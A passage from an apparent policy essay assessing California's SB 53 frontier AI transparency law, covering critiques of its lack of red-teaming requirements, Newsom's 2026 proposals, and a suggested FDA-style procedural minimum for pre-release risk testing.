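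Others have reached similar conclusions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rated SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only vague or partial alignment on eight and none on the other two. Its criticism that SB 53 does not require red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, bears directly on thoroughness. The overall rating is less relevant, because the two principles with no alignment concerned explainability and matters such as the origin of training data, which have little to do with how hard a company looks for catastrophic risks. Even Bommasani and colleagues, whose study inspired SB 53, wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient", in a passage that ARI quotes. Their example was the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding of smoking despite the available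 evidence.

SB 53's first year offers mixed support for the idea that transparency produces the evidence for better laws. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, a power to shut AI systems down in an emergency and a cap on AI systems that improve themselves. California is therefore moving from transparency toward standards, much as SB 53's defenders hoped. But the year's most influential evidence, about the break-in at Hugging Face, came from the companies' voluntary announcements. Officials may have learned more from the confidential reports under SB 53, but the public cannot know whether they did.

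The speed of change is a weak argument against a simple procedural minimum. A statute could require developers to assess each listed kind of risk at least once before every release, using a method of their choice that could realistically detect the danger. Developers A and B would then both break the law by releasing an untested model, even though B had promised less.

Somebody would have to decide which methods are good enough, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that detailed rules can destroy the flexibility that makes planning laws attractive. The Food and Drug Administration addressed this problem by publishing guidance that describes the safety controls it would probably accept. A food processor may use different controls if it can show scientifically that they make the product equally safe. An AI agency could do the same for biological testing by publishing an example of an acceptable trial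 and letting a developer substitute a cheaper test if the developer could show that it would detect the same danger.
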